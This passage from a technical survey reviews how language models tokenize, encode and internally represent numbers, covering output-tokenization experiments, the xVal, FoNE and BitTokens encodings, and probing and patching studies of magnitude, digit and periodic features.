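Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) argue in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* that these results depend on how a model writes numbers. Most other explanations concern how it reads them. A model computes each new token in one pass through its layers. To answer 347 + 231 with the single token "578", it has to work out all three digits in one pass. If it writes "5", "7" and "8" as separate tokens, it has three passes and can use the digits it has already written.

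The training signal differs too. With a vocabulary of 1,000 whole-number tokens, the model makes one choice among 1,000. If the correct answer is 578, probability given to 577 doesn't reduce the loss, even though the first two digits match. With separate digits, the model makes three choices among ten, each with its own loss. If two models give the same probabilities to all possible answers, their total loss is still the same, because the probability of "578" is the product of the probabilities of its digits. But the network has to produce those probabilities differently in each case.

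A language model normally uses the same tokenizer for input and output, so other studies could not separate the effects of the two. Baeumel and colleagues therefore trained small networks from scratch with all four combinations of input and output tokenizers. Each network had about 3.4 million parameters and learned only to add numbers whose sum is at most 999. They trained 720 networks, varying the learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and random starting point.

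In the main experiment, they reversed the digits, so that 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. The network then writes the ones digit, 8, first, so every carry goes to a digit it has yet to write. They repeated the experiment with the digits in ordinary order. The table shows average accuracy for the best four or five saved networks of each kind, with the tokens in ordinary order for readability. The averages in the last column are calculated from the individual results.

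| Input | Output | Accuracy, digits reversed | Accuracy, ordinary order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, = | 5, 7, 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 347, +, 231, = | 5, 7, 8 | 98.6% | 100% |
| 3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, = | 578 | 98.9% | 95.7% |
| 347, +, 231, = | 578 | 85.3% | 89.9% |

Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the differences in performance come from the output and are "largely invariant to input tokenization". The first column of results does not support this. Writing digits instead of whole numbers raised accuracy by 13 points in networks that read whole numbers, and reading digits raised it by 14 points in networks that wrote whole numbers. The input therefore made about as much difference as the output, and only the networks that both read and wrote whole numbers did badly. In ordinary order the output mattered more, but reading digits still helped the networks that wrote whole numbers.

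Their conclusion rests on training curves, from runs at a learning rate of 0.0001, that look alike for networks with the same kind of output. The five best networks that read digits and wrote whole numbers all used a learning rate of 0.001, and at that rate reading digits had a clear advantage.

The results in this table are also noisy, so differences of a few points mean little. When a network uses one token for each whole number in both input and output, reversing the digits only relabels the tokens, like swapping "4" and "9" throughout the training data. The task is equally hard either way, yet the average accuracy was 85.3% in one experiment and 89.9% in the other.

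### Which digits a network has worked out

Evidence from inside the networks fits the argument better. Baeumel and colleagues trained linear probes to read each digit of the answer from the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the network begins to write. In the main experiment, the probes for networks that wrote the whole number at once could read all three digits by the last layer. For networks that wrote one digit at a time, the probes could read the next digit, but their accuracy on the other two stayed close to the 10% expected from guessing. With both kinds of input, the networks had computed only what they needed for the next token.

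When the digits are in ordinary order, a network has to know something about the second digit of the answer to write the first. The answer to 347 + 231 begins with 5, but the answer to 347 + 261 begins with 6, because 4 + 6 produces a carry. In this version, the last-layer probe found the second digit 29% of the time if the network read digits and 69% of the time if it read whole numbers. For the third digit, the figures were 13% and 56%. The loss at the first digit rewards knowledge of later digits only when it helps the network get the first digit right. The difference between the two kinds of input is another sign that the form of the input matters.

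It is unclear how far this applies to large models, which learn from varied text and can write out intermediate steps. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found that Llama 3, which writes 578 as a single token, uses largely separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds. When they copied the state of the units neurons from 261 + 512 = 773 into the model during 347 + 231, the answer could change from 578 to 573. This worked for the units digit in about half of the additions they tried with the 8-billion-parameter version. The 2026 paper says that models with single-digit tokens develop only one such group, and cites this as indirect support for the role of the output. However, the 2025 paper reports groups for separate digit positions in both types of model, including Gemma 2, which writes one digit at a time.

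Zheng and colleagues' result also shows that how numbers are input matters in a large model. They changed only how Llama 3.1 received the digits, and the models in their study generally kept writing with their usual tokens.

Comparing two models on arithmetic partly compares their tokenizers. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on mathematical or numerical reasoning from leading language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Only 11 papers, or about 9%, mentioned how the models split numbers into tokens. Another 83, or 69%, compared models with single-digit and multi-digit tokens without saying so. The survey does not show how often this changed a paper's conclusions. Baeumel and colleagues selected papers by words in their titles, such as "math" and "arithmetic", so the sample may not represent the whole field.

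### xVal: scaling a vector by the number

A model could avoid the problems of splitting numerals by receiving each number as a single vector computed from its value. The simplest version, *xVal* (Golkar, Pettee and colleagues, 2023), replaces every number in a text with the same token, [NUM], and multiplies that token's embedding by the number. For John's height, the model receives 1.75 times the [NUM] vector. The input changes smoothly with the value, so the vectors for 1.75 and 1.76 are close together.

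To write a number, the model first predicts the [NUM] token as it would any other token. A separate output, the number head, then supplies the value. Training minimizes the squared difference between this value and the true one, so larger errors are penalized more.

Golkar and colleagues tested xVal on temperature records from 60 to 90 weather stations at a time. They hid the last set of temperatures and trained models to fill it in. They compared xVal with four vocabularies that round numbers to three significant digits and write each in one to five tokens.

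| Encoding | Tokens per number | Number tokens in the vocabulary | Mean squared error (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign and digits together, separate exponent | 2 | 1,816 | 52.7 |
| One token for each rounded number | 1 | 28,800 | 4.54 |
| xVal | 1 | 1 | 4.29 |

xVal's error was less than a tenth of that of the two-token encoding. But the vocabulary with one token for each rounded number did nearly as well, although it treats neighbouring values as unrelated symbols. The difference between it and xVal is smaller than the stated uncertainty of xVal's result. Most of the gain in this test therefore seems to come from using one token per number, which also shortens the text, rather than from continuity. xVal's clearer advantage was speed. It needed 9 hours for the same amount of training that took the other single-token model 19 hours.

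The two-token model often predicted 0.1 when the true value was close to 1, a kind of mistake that xVal cannot make. In the two-token notation, 0.1 combines the most common digits with the most common exponent, although the two rarely occurred together in the data.

xVal has trouble with large ranges. Most language models rescale each vector to a standard length before a layer processes it, and this removes most of the difference between 2 times a vector and 200 times the same vector. Users of xVal therefore have to squeeze their data into a narrow range, from −5 to 5, which leaves little precision if the original numbers vary widely. Golkar and colleagues also tried several [NUM] vectors, each sensitive to a different order of magnitude:

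$$\sum_{i=-k}^{k} \tanh(x\cdot 10^i)\,[\mathrm{NUM}_i]$$

The function tanh levels off at 1. With k = 1, the number 3 has the weights 0.29, 0.995 and 1.00, while 30 has 0.995, 1.00 and 1.00, so only the first vector clearly distinguishes the two numbers. In the temperature test, using more vectors lowered the error slightly, to 4.11 thousandths at best.

The number head also returns only one value. Training with squared error pushes that value towards the average of the possible values, so the head cannot show that a missing number is either in the thousands or in the millions.

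### FoNE: a set of dials

FoNE, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2026, represents a number with sines and cosines. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) had found similar periodic patterns, which nobody had designed, in the number embeddings of ordinary language models.

Each sine and cosine pair works like the hand of a dial that makes a full turn every $T$ units:

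$$\left[\cos\frac{2\pi x}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi x}{T}\right]$$

FoNE uses dials with periods of 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, along with smaller periods for decimals. For 347, the period-10 dial is at 0.7 of a turn, the period-100 dial at 0.47, and the period-1,000 dial at 0.347. The resulting vectors all have the same length, so rescaling does not destroy the information, and the dials together can cover a large range precisely. To write a number, the model produces dial positions, and a fixed procedure matches each digit to the closest of the positions for 0 to 9.

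Addition is easy with dials, because the angles simply add up.

| Period | 347 | 265 | Total | After removing full turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.347 | 0.265 | 0.612 | 0.612 |

The result is the encoding of 612, and no dial needed any information from another. The carries take care of themselves because each dial also includes the lower digits. In terms of complex numbers, which combine the sine and cosine, the encoding of a sum is the product of the two encodings:

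$$e^{2\pi i(x+y)/T} = e^{2\pi i x/T}\cdot e^{2\pi i y/T}$$

Multiplication has no such rule. To find the dial position for $xy$, you would have to turn the dial by the angle for $x$ a total of $y$ times. That is easy if $y$ is always 3, but here $y$ is also given only as a set of dial positions, and a single dial does not show how many full turns it has made. Kreitner and colleagues argue that a network therefore has to recover the digits of both numbers, multiply them, deal with the carries, and turn the result back into angles. (The last digit of a product of whole numbers is an exception, because it depends only on their last digits.)

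They also tried encoding the logarithm of each number. Since $\ln(xy) = \ln x + \ln y$, this made multiplication as easy as addition had been, but it made addition hard. They tried to build a model that used both encodings and chose between them, but did not succeed.

### BitTokens: the computer's own format

Kreitner and colleagues' alternative, BitTokens, uses the 64 bits with which most computers store decimal numbers. One bit gives the sign, 11 give an exponent $E$, and 52 give the digits of a binary fraction:

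$$v = (-1)^s\,(1 + \text{fraction})\times 2^{E-1023}$$

| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.75 = (1 + ½ + ¼) × 2⁰ | 0 | 01111111111 | 1100…0 |
| 3.5 = (1 + ½ + ¼) × 2¹ | 0 | 10000000000 | 1100…0 |

Each bit of the number becomes one entry of the vector, either −1 or 1. The vector also contains the bits of the number's reciprocal, which lets the model treat division as multiplication. The format keeps 15 to 17 significant digits and covers numbers as large as 10^308. Multiplication is easier for the network than with sines and cosines, because it can add the exponents and work directly with the bits of the fraction.

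BitTokens lacks the smoothness of xVal. The encodings of 1.75 and 3.5 differ in every bit of the exponent, and 7 differs from 8 in four bits but from 3 in only two. Because training uses a separate cross-entropy for each bit, an answer of 8 can have a higher loss than an answer of 3 when the right answer is 7.

Predicting each bit separately also makes it hard to express uncertainty. If a model considers 1.75 and 3.5 equally likely, it should give each of the 11 exponent bits a 50% probability of being 1, because the two numbers differ in all of them. Sampling each bit separately from these probabilities would usually produce a completely different number, possibly an enormous one. Kreitner and colleagues avoid this by always choosing the more probable value of each bit, which gives a single answer but no usable predictive distribution.

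### Training results

Kreitner and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 117 million parameters on web text, comparisons, sorting and arithmetic together. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged from tiny fractions to hundreds of trillions. The table shows how often the models got the answer exactly right and how many tokens a multiplication took on average, including the question.

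| | Addition | Multiplication | Division | Tokens per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to three digits per token | 93% | 29% | 38% | 31.5 |
| Single digits | 96% | 78% | 51% | 49.7 |
| xVal | 0.2% | 3% | 1% | 8.3 |
| FoNE | 77% | 16% | 14% | 8.3 |
| BitTokens | 98% | 98% | 98% | 7.9 |

FoNE scores far better on addition than on multiplication, which fits the theory. The test disadvantages xVal, which Golkar and colleagues designed for scientific data within a limited range, where a close approximation is often enough.

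BitTokens also had the lowest perplexity on web text, at 49, compared with 64 for single digits and 75 for tokens of up to three digits. This doesn't show that BitTokens improves language learning by that much, because the training procedure gave more examples to whichever tasks a model was doing badly on. A model that learned arithmetic quickly therefore trained on more text. When the models trained on text alone, their perplexities were much closer, at 28, 30 and 33.

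The success of BitTokens depends heavily on a training curriculum that starts with easy problems and moves on to harder ones as the model improves. Scores roughly measure the share of significant digits a model gets right before its first error. With the curriculum, BitTokens scored 99% on multiplication and single-digit tokens scored 89%. Without it, BitTokens fell to 39% and single-digit tokens to 48%. Using decimal digits instead of bits lowered the BitTokens multiplication score to 53%, and leaving out the reciprocal lowered its division score from nearly 100% to 35%.

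BitTokens did poorly at averaging lists of two to five numbers, even when the model was trained only on this task. It scored 53%, compared with 97% for single-digit tokens and 98% for tokens of up to three digits. The model did well when the numbers began with the same digits, such as 5231.41 and 5231.67, and much worse when they differed greatly in size. Kreitner and colleagues suggest that models with several tokens per number have an advantage because they make a separate pass for each token and can use the digits they have already written as intermediate results. A single token saves time, but the model has to finish the entire calculation in one pass, which is the same limit that Baeumel and colleagues describe.

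### Keeping the digits and adding the value

A model can avoid this limit if it receives a number's value in addition to its digits. Dutulescu and colleagues put a special token in front of each numeral, so that "14 apples" becomes "[num] 1 4 apples". A small network computes the vector for this token from the number.

Writing a number is more complicated, because its value is not known in advance. When the model predicts the special token, it computes a provisional vector from its current hidden state, then writes the digits with this vector in its context. Training moves the provisional vector closer to the one for the true number. The model is also trained to write the digits with each of the two vectors, because with the true vector alone it could learn to rely on a vector that already contains the answer. This takes two passes for each training example, which doubles the computation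 needed for training.

Dutulescu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models from scratch on arithmetic, comparisons and conversions between formats, with numbers of up to seven digits. The ordinary model, which used one token per digit, answered 68.7% of the questions exactly right. Adding a vector computed from each number's value raised this to 72.0% or 72.4%, depending on the type of network that computed the vector. A simpler method, in which the model writes the number of digits before each numeral, scored 63.3% overall but was the best of the four on one-digit and two-digit numbers.

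The gain is modest compared with those of BitTokens, although the tests are too different for a direct comparison. It is also unclear whether the gain comes from magnitude itself. Both versions of the small network receive the number as a series of decimal digits, along with its sign and length, so the special token may help partly because it summarises the numeral before the model processes it piece by piece.

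### Adding an encoding to a trained model

These methods would be far more useful to developers if they worked with models already trained on trillions of words. Zheng and colleagues showed that changing how digits are grouped can help such models without further training. A new number encoding is a bigger change, because an existing model was not trained on the new vectors and has no number head.

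Feeding such vectors into a language model is simple, because a small trained layer can convert the encoding into a vector of the right size. *Tokenizing Numerical and Embedding Features for LLM RecSys* (2026) does this in a product recommender, encoding the prices of items a user has clicked on as sines and cosines. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) combines sines and cosines with the number's sign and the logarithm of its size, so the encoding also includes rough magnitude. One version replaces the number's token with the vector, and the other keeps the ordinary text and adds the vector to it.

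Whether a large pretrained model would become better at arithmetic this way is still an open question. Kreitner and colleagues tested BitTokens only on small models they trained from scratch. Golkar and colleagues also trained their models from scratch, and Dutulescu and colleagues leave pretrained models to future work.

Encoding only a number's value also causes problems in general text, because it cannot distinguish 1.7 from 1.70, or the postcode 02139 from the number 2139. Kreitner and colleagues' software does not read scientific notation as a single number, since the notation itself may matter. They suggest separate tokens for whole numbers and decimals, and note that a model would also have to learn how many digits to write in a given context. They do not know whether the encoding would help or hinder a model in remembering numerical facts, such as the year of an event.

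## 2023 to 2026: magnitude, digits and periodic features inside large models

FoNE uses periodic features chosen by hand, but ordinary language models learn something similar from text. Researchers have described what these models learn as a direction along which numbers lie in order of size, a separate code for each digit, or a set of waves with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. These descriptions differ in which numbers they place close together, so they predict different mistakes.

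### The neighbours of 19

The table shows where each code would put the numbers 19, 20 and 29. Positions on a circle or dial are fractions of a full turn.

| Code | 19 | 20 | 29 | Closer to 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 19 | 20 | 29 | 20 |
| Logarithm (base 10) | 1.28 | 1.30 | 1.46 | 20 |
| One circle per digit (tens, ones) | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.0 | 0.2, 0.9 | 29 |
| Dial with period 10 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 29 |
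| Dial with period 100 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 20 |

A dial with period 10 has the same position for 19 and 29, and is equivalent to a digit circle for the last digit. Between 19 and 20, the digit circle for the tens jumps by a tenth of a turn, while the period-100 dial moves by only a hundredth.

Noise in a magnitude code should produce near misses, such as 21 instead of 20, while noise in a digit code should change only one digit. A model with an accurate period-10 feature but only a rough estimate of size should get the last digit right and be off by 10 or 20.

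### A direction for magnitude

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) trained linear probes on LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The models read addition questions with numbers of 2 to 10 digits, and the probes predicted each number from the hidden state at its last digit. At every layer, the predictions correlated strongly with the true values, but fewer than half were within 1% of them. More flexible probes with an extra layer had no clear advantage.

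The probes predicted the logarithm of each number, so on their scale the distance from 10 to 20 is the same as the distance from 1,000 to 2,000. "Linearly" in the title means that a linear probe can recover the value, not that the numbers are evenly spaced.

The high correlations are also less impressive than they look, because the number of digits almost determines the logarithm over such a wide range. If the numbers of each length were evenly spread, a probe that used only the length would have an $R^2$ of about 0.99. In the first layer of LLaMA-2-7B, the probe seems to have recovered little more than length, since its predictions for numbers of the same length formed horizontal bands. By layer 10, the predictions were close to the true values.

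A probe trained to predict numbers' values can distort the layout of the vectors to fit those values. To avoid this, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA) in *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025). PCA finds the direction in which the vectors vary most, without using the values. The researchers gave six models prompts such as "57=57, 803=803, 12=12, 99=" and took the hidden state at the last equals sign. The numbers came from groups around the powers of ten.

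They measured order by rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is perfect. They measured spacing by a factor β, the ratio of each step between successive powers of ten to the step before it. On an ordinary number line, the step from 100 to 1,000 is ten times as long as the step from 10 to 100, so β is 10. On a logarithmic scale, the steps are equal and β is 1. The last column gives β for a direction fitted to the values.

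| | Rank correlation (PCA) | β (PCA) | β (fitted to the values) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.97 | 0.83 | 2.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 1.05 | 14.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.95 | 0.58 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.94 | 0.54 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.93 | 1.33 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.41 | 1.14 | 2.0 |

In five of the six models, the main direction puts numbers in order and compresses large ones at least roughly as much as a logarithm does. But the order is coarse. With five groups, a direction that ranked the groups correctly but shuffled the numbers within each would still have a rank correlation of 0.96. Length may also explain part of the result. When AlQuabeh and colleagues replaced the numbers with random strings of letters and ranked them as base-26 numbers, the correlation was 0.89 in both Pythia and Mistral. It was much lower in LLaMA-2 (0.45) and GPT-2 (0.11), so the evidence for magnitude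 is better in those two models.

### Circles and waves

A rough magnitude cannot explain how models add numbers exactly. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, Levy and Geva (2024) looked for the individual digits. For numbers up to 2,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, they trained probes to place each digit on a circle. The probes got every digit right for 91% of unseen numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral. Accuracy for digits in other bases was mostly below 20%. The base-10 result is more surprising for Llama, because each number up to 999 enters the model as a single token, not as separate digits.

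A probe that placed the whole number on one circle with 2,000 positions was right less than 1% of the time. Levy and Geva take this as evidence against the model encoding the number's value as a whole. But this probe had to distinguish 2,000 positions, while the probes for individual digits had to distinguish only ten, so a model could hold a good estimate of magnitude and still fail this test.

Other researchers described the same kind of structure as waves. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a one-layer network trained on addition that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, placed numbers on circles and added them by rotation. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Tianyi Zhou and colleagues looked for waves in GPT-2 XL, a model trained on ordinary text. They trained it further on sums of two numbers up to 260, until it was right 99.7%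 of the time, and then examined how each part of the network changed the scores of the possible answers.

For 15 + 93 = 108, one layer raised the scores of all even numbers, another raised those of all numbers ending in 8, and many layers raised those of numbers near 108. Long waves gave the approximate size of the answer, and short waves identified the exact number. The sum of the five strongest waves alone gave 108 the highest score.

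Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined a line with waves. They modelled the hidden state for a number $a$ between 0 and 99 as a fixed matrix $C$ times nine quantities:

$$h_a \approx C\,\Big[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T=2,5,10,100\,\Big]$$

With a single period, the points would form a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark use this name for the whole structure. It fitted GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, so a model can have both a direction for magnitude and a set of periodic features.

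Kantamneni and Tegmark traced how GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, adds numbers that it represents as helices. Layers 9 to 14 mostly copy the two numbers' helices to the last token. Layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers. They suspect that layers 14 to 18 use trigonometric identities such as $\cos(a+b)=\cos a\cos b-\sin a\sin b$, but they could not isolate this calculation.

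They also tested whether a line alone would be enough for addition. A straight line fitted GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99 with an $R^2$ of 0.997, yet adding positions along it gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for sums below 100, compared with more than 80% for GPT-J itself. Over this range, an $R^2$ of 0.997 means a typical error of 1.6 per number. Adding two numbers raises the typical error to about 2.2, and if the errors follow a bell curve, the sum rounds to the right integer only about 18% of the time. A feature with period 10 needs far less precision, because it only has to separate ten positions.

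### Which mistakes models make

Errors in addition are mostly what we would expect if models represented numbers as digits or periodic features rather than as points on a number line. When Levy and Geva had Llama 3 8B add seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by an exact multiple of 10 or 100. With four to eight numbers, about 80% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit.

Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in several other models. Multiples of 10 made up 73% of the errors for Phi-2, 87% for PaLM-2, 93% for GPT-J, and 100% for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The team also trained GPT-2 XL on the same additions from random starting weights, without first training it on text. This version learned no short waves and was right 94.4% of the time. Its wrong answers were often off by one, as expected if it encoded numbers by magnitude.

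Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 46% of GPT-J's wrong answers in addition problems were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high. The model's scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10, so numbers 10 away from the right one also score highly. A slight general preference for smaller numbers explains why more of the errors are low. Failure to carry would also produce answers that are 10 too low, but these should then have been more common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, and they were not.

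Number comparisons also suggest that Llama 3 8B does not rely on magnitude. Levy and Geva asked the model which of two numbers was larger when they differed in one digit. If it relied on magnitude, it should have been most accurate when the hundreds digit differed. It was right 92% of the time for hundreds, 97% for tens and 94% for ones.

None of these errors can distinguish digit circles from waves, because both predict mistakes that leave the last digit intact.

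### Probes with the right shape

If a model represents numbers as waves, a linear probe is unsuitable for recovering their values. The sine-and-cosine probe of Kadlčík and colleagues did consistently better than linear probes and a probe based on binary digits. It worked well on every model except OLMo 2 32B, the largest OLMo model they tested. That model's embeddings had little wave structure, yet it made errors in only 0.05% of additions, so accurate addition does not require clear waves in the embeddings.

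Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared the number embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. In every model, the same 63 frequencies were the strongest. They chose 63 because it was the largest number for which the agreement was perfect, so the exact figure means little. The embeddings of random tokens that the models share did not show this agreement. All eight models have one token for each integer from 0 to 999, and the agreement might be weaker among models that split numbers differently.

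The waves also persist beyond the embeddings. Štefánik and colleagues took hidden states from ordinary sentences about subjects such as medicine and cooking, and trained probes that fit the frequency of each wave. The probes were usually more than 90% accurate on unseen numbers, and most of the weak results came from the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer also worked on the others.

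When a numeral spans several tokens, the last token carries information about the earlier ones. In a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the probe recovered the preceding group of digits from the last token 99% of the time, but almost never recovered the group five tokens back.

Probes trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary sentences, while probes trained on ordinary sentences worked on both kinds of text. Many of the earlier studies used only arithmetic prompts or bare numbers, so their probes might not work on a news article.

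### Peaks that a probe cannot read

A Fourier transform easily detects periodic structure by measuring how strongly a set of vectors repeats at each period. Fu and colleagues applied it to Transformers (the type of network behind most chatbots) as large as DeepSeek-V3, to several other types of language model, and to older word embeddings such as GloVe. All of them showed peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The same peaks appeared in a count of how often each numeral from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text, presumably because people often write round numbers. A peak may therefore reflect only how common each numeral is.

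A stricter test is whether a linear probe can read a number's remainder from its embedding. Fu and colleagues scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which for a remainder after division by $T$ is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}$$

The table compares networks trained on the same 10 billion tokens. Guessing gives a score of 0% and perfect accuracy gives 100%. Gated DeltaNet is a recent type of recurrent network, and residual connections add each layer's input to its output.

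| | Remainder after dividing by 2 | Remainder after dividing by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96% | 85% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 95% | 78% |
| LSTM with residual connections | 85% | 39% |
| LSTM | chance | chance |
| Frequency of each numeral | chance | chance |

The ordinary LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer, but a probe could not use it. Making the LSTM shallower did not help, but adding residual connections did. So a network's design affects what it learns from the same text.

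Fu and colleagues proved a theorem that explains how this can happen. Group the numbers by their remainder after division by $T$. The power at period $T$, including the shorter waves that fit evenly into it, measures only how far apart the groups' average vectors are. A probe also needs the numbers within each group to stay together. The theorem has two parts:

- If this power is zero, no linear probe can do better than chance.
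- The power can be as large as you like, and the best linear probe may still do hardly better than chance.

Their proof of the second part places each number on a line. Write a number as $10m + r$, where $r$ is its last digit, and give it the position

$$e = r + Bm$$

With $B = 0.001$, 19 is at 9.001, 29 is at 9.002 and 20 is at 0.002. Numbers with the same last digit form tight clusters, and a linear probe can read the digit perfectly. With $B = 10$, the position is the number itself, as on an ordinary number line. The averages of the last-digit groups are exactly as far apart as before, so the power is the same, but the last digits now run from 0 to 9 repeatedly along the line. A linear probe can read size from this line, but it can only cut the line into ten stretches, so for the numbers from 0 to 999 it gets the last digit right at most 10.9% of the time.

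The theorem needs two qualifications. An ordinary number line has power at period 10 but no visible peak there, because nearby periods have about as much, so the LSTM is better evidence that a linear probe can fail despite a clear peak. The first part of the theorem is also too strong as stated. Power must be greater than zero for a linear probe to be right every time, but a probe can beat chance without it. For example, if three even numbers are at −1, −1 and 2, and three odd numbers are at 1, 1 and −2, both groups average zero and there is no power at period 2, yet the rule "positive means odd" is right for four of the six.

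### Where the remainders come from

Fu and colleagues then changed the training data or the Transformer's context length. The peaks remained after every change, but the remainders became harder to decode.

| Change | κ for the remainder after dividing by 10 |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| At most 8 numbers can affect each other | 77% |
| At most 2 numbers | 53% |
| Each number is isolated from all others | 45% |
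| The model sees 64 tokens at a time | 72% |
| The model sees 2 tokens at a time | 41% |
| Number sequences moved to other texts | 29% |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | chance |

The link between numbers and the words around them contributes most, since breaking it did more damage than any other change except random replacement. Other nearby numbers and a longer context also contribute. A model given only two tokens at a time still does fairly well, so even the word just before a number carries some information about its last digit.

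In eight published models, from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-V3, probes recovered a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 almost perfectly. Results for other divisors varied by model. For division by 3, κ was at chance for GPT-2, 34% for Llama-3.2-1B and nearly 100% for Llama-3-8B. For division by 7, only DeepSeek-V3 did well, at 84%.

Models can learn the same structure from arithmetic without any text, if the tokenizer splits the numbers. When a model with three-digit tokens adds 456 and 789, the last token of the sum is 245, the remainder of 1,245 after division by 1,000. Models trained on sums of numbers with up to nine digits therefore had to learn remainders, and probes could read them almost perfectly. Models trained on sums that fit in one token didn't need remainders, and probe accuracy stayed near chance. The periods also depend on the number system. Training on addition in base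 15 made remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 readable, while base 16 produced no readable remainders. Fu and colleagues explain that base 15 splits into separate problems for 3 and 5, but 16 has no such factors.

### Weber's law and the logarithmic scale

Under Weber's law, the smallest difference that people can notice between two quantities is proportional to their size, so 100 and 110 are about as hard to tell apart as 10 and 11. A logarithmic scale would produce this pattern. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether language models represent numbers on such a scale and whether their answers follow the law.

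Cacioli put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into short sentences and measured the distance between every pair of hidden states in the upper half of two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Differences between the numbers' logarithms predicted these distances better than differences between the numbers themselves at all 16 layers in both models. In Llama's best layers, the logarithmic differences accounted for 83% to 88% of the variation, compared with 14% to 32% for the plain differences. Logarithmic differences were also the better predictor for durations and spatial lengths.

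AlQuabeh and colleagues found a logarithmic scale, and Zhu and colleagues found a linear one. These findings conflict little, because Zhu and colleagues' probes predicted logarithms. Cacioli does see a conflict and proposes that both are right. Cacioli correctly notes that a smooth logarithmic curve is nearly straight over short stretches, so a linear probe can read values from it even though the whole scale is compressed.

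The test also can't rule out periodic features. Of the 17 numbers from 10 upwards, 16 end in 0 (the exception is 15), so the distances don't show whether the model represents 19 as closer to 20 or to 29.

The answers followed Weber's law less closely than the vectors did. On questions such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is larger, Llama was right 79% of the time and did better when the ratio between the numbers was larger. Mistral was right 75% of the time, but its accuracy depended more on the difference between the numbers. Both models performed at chance when comparing durations or distances, although many of these questions mixed units, such as "1 year" and "200 days", and so also required a conversion. Accuracy also depended on the prompt's wording. With ordinary numerals, Mistral scored 50% on one set of comparisons and at least 97% on another.

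### Changing the vectors

Activation patching tests which information a model uses by copying a hidden state from one prompt into the model while it processes another.

Kantamneni and Tegmark compared their helix with other descriptions of GPT-J's hidden states. They replaced the hidden state for one number in an addition problem with each description's approximation of the state for a different number, then measured how much the model's score for the new correct answer rose.

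| What they copied in | Rise in the score |
|---|---|
| The full hidden state | 8.3 |
| Helix (line and waves) | 7.2 |
| Waves only | 6.8 |
| Nine main directions from PCA | 6.1 |
| Polynomial in the number | 3.1 |

The waves accounted for most of the effect, and the line added little. Size may still matter, because the period-100 wave also encodes rough size. Removing the helix from the hidden states harmed addition about as much as removing the states entirely. The PCA directions worked better than the helix for dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving a simple equation, so GPT-J seems to use other information about numbers as well.

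Each layer of a Transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Zhou and colleagues removed long or short waves from GPT-2 XL, which was right 99.7% of the time before the change.

| Part altered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
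| Feed-forward | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

Without long waves in the feed-forward parts, the model tended to miss by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without short waves in the attention parts, its errors were smaller than 6. The model therefore used long waves for the approximate size and short waves for the exact number.

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B problems such as 375 + 0 and rotated one digit's circle by half a turn, which should change that digit by 5 and the answer to, say, 325. The model gave exactly the intended answer 10% to 15% of the time and came close about another half of the time or slightly less. A similar change along a linear magnitude direction produced the intended answer less than 1% of the time. The digit circles clearly affect the answer, but the low rate of exact matches suggests that the model also holds the number in other forms,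 or that some information had already moved to later tokens.

The magnitude direction also affects the model's answers when the test does not require an exact number. Zhu and colleagues pushed Mistral-7B's hidden states along this direction and got a larger answer up to 73% of the time. Any larger answer counted as a success, so the experiment did not measure how precisely the direction influences size.

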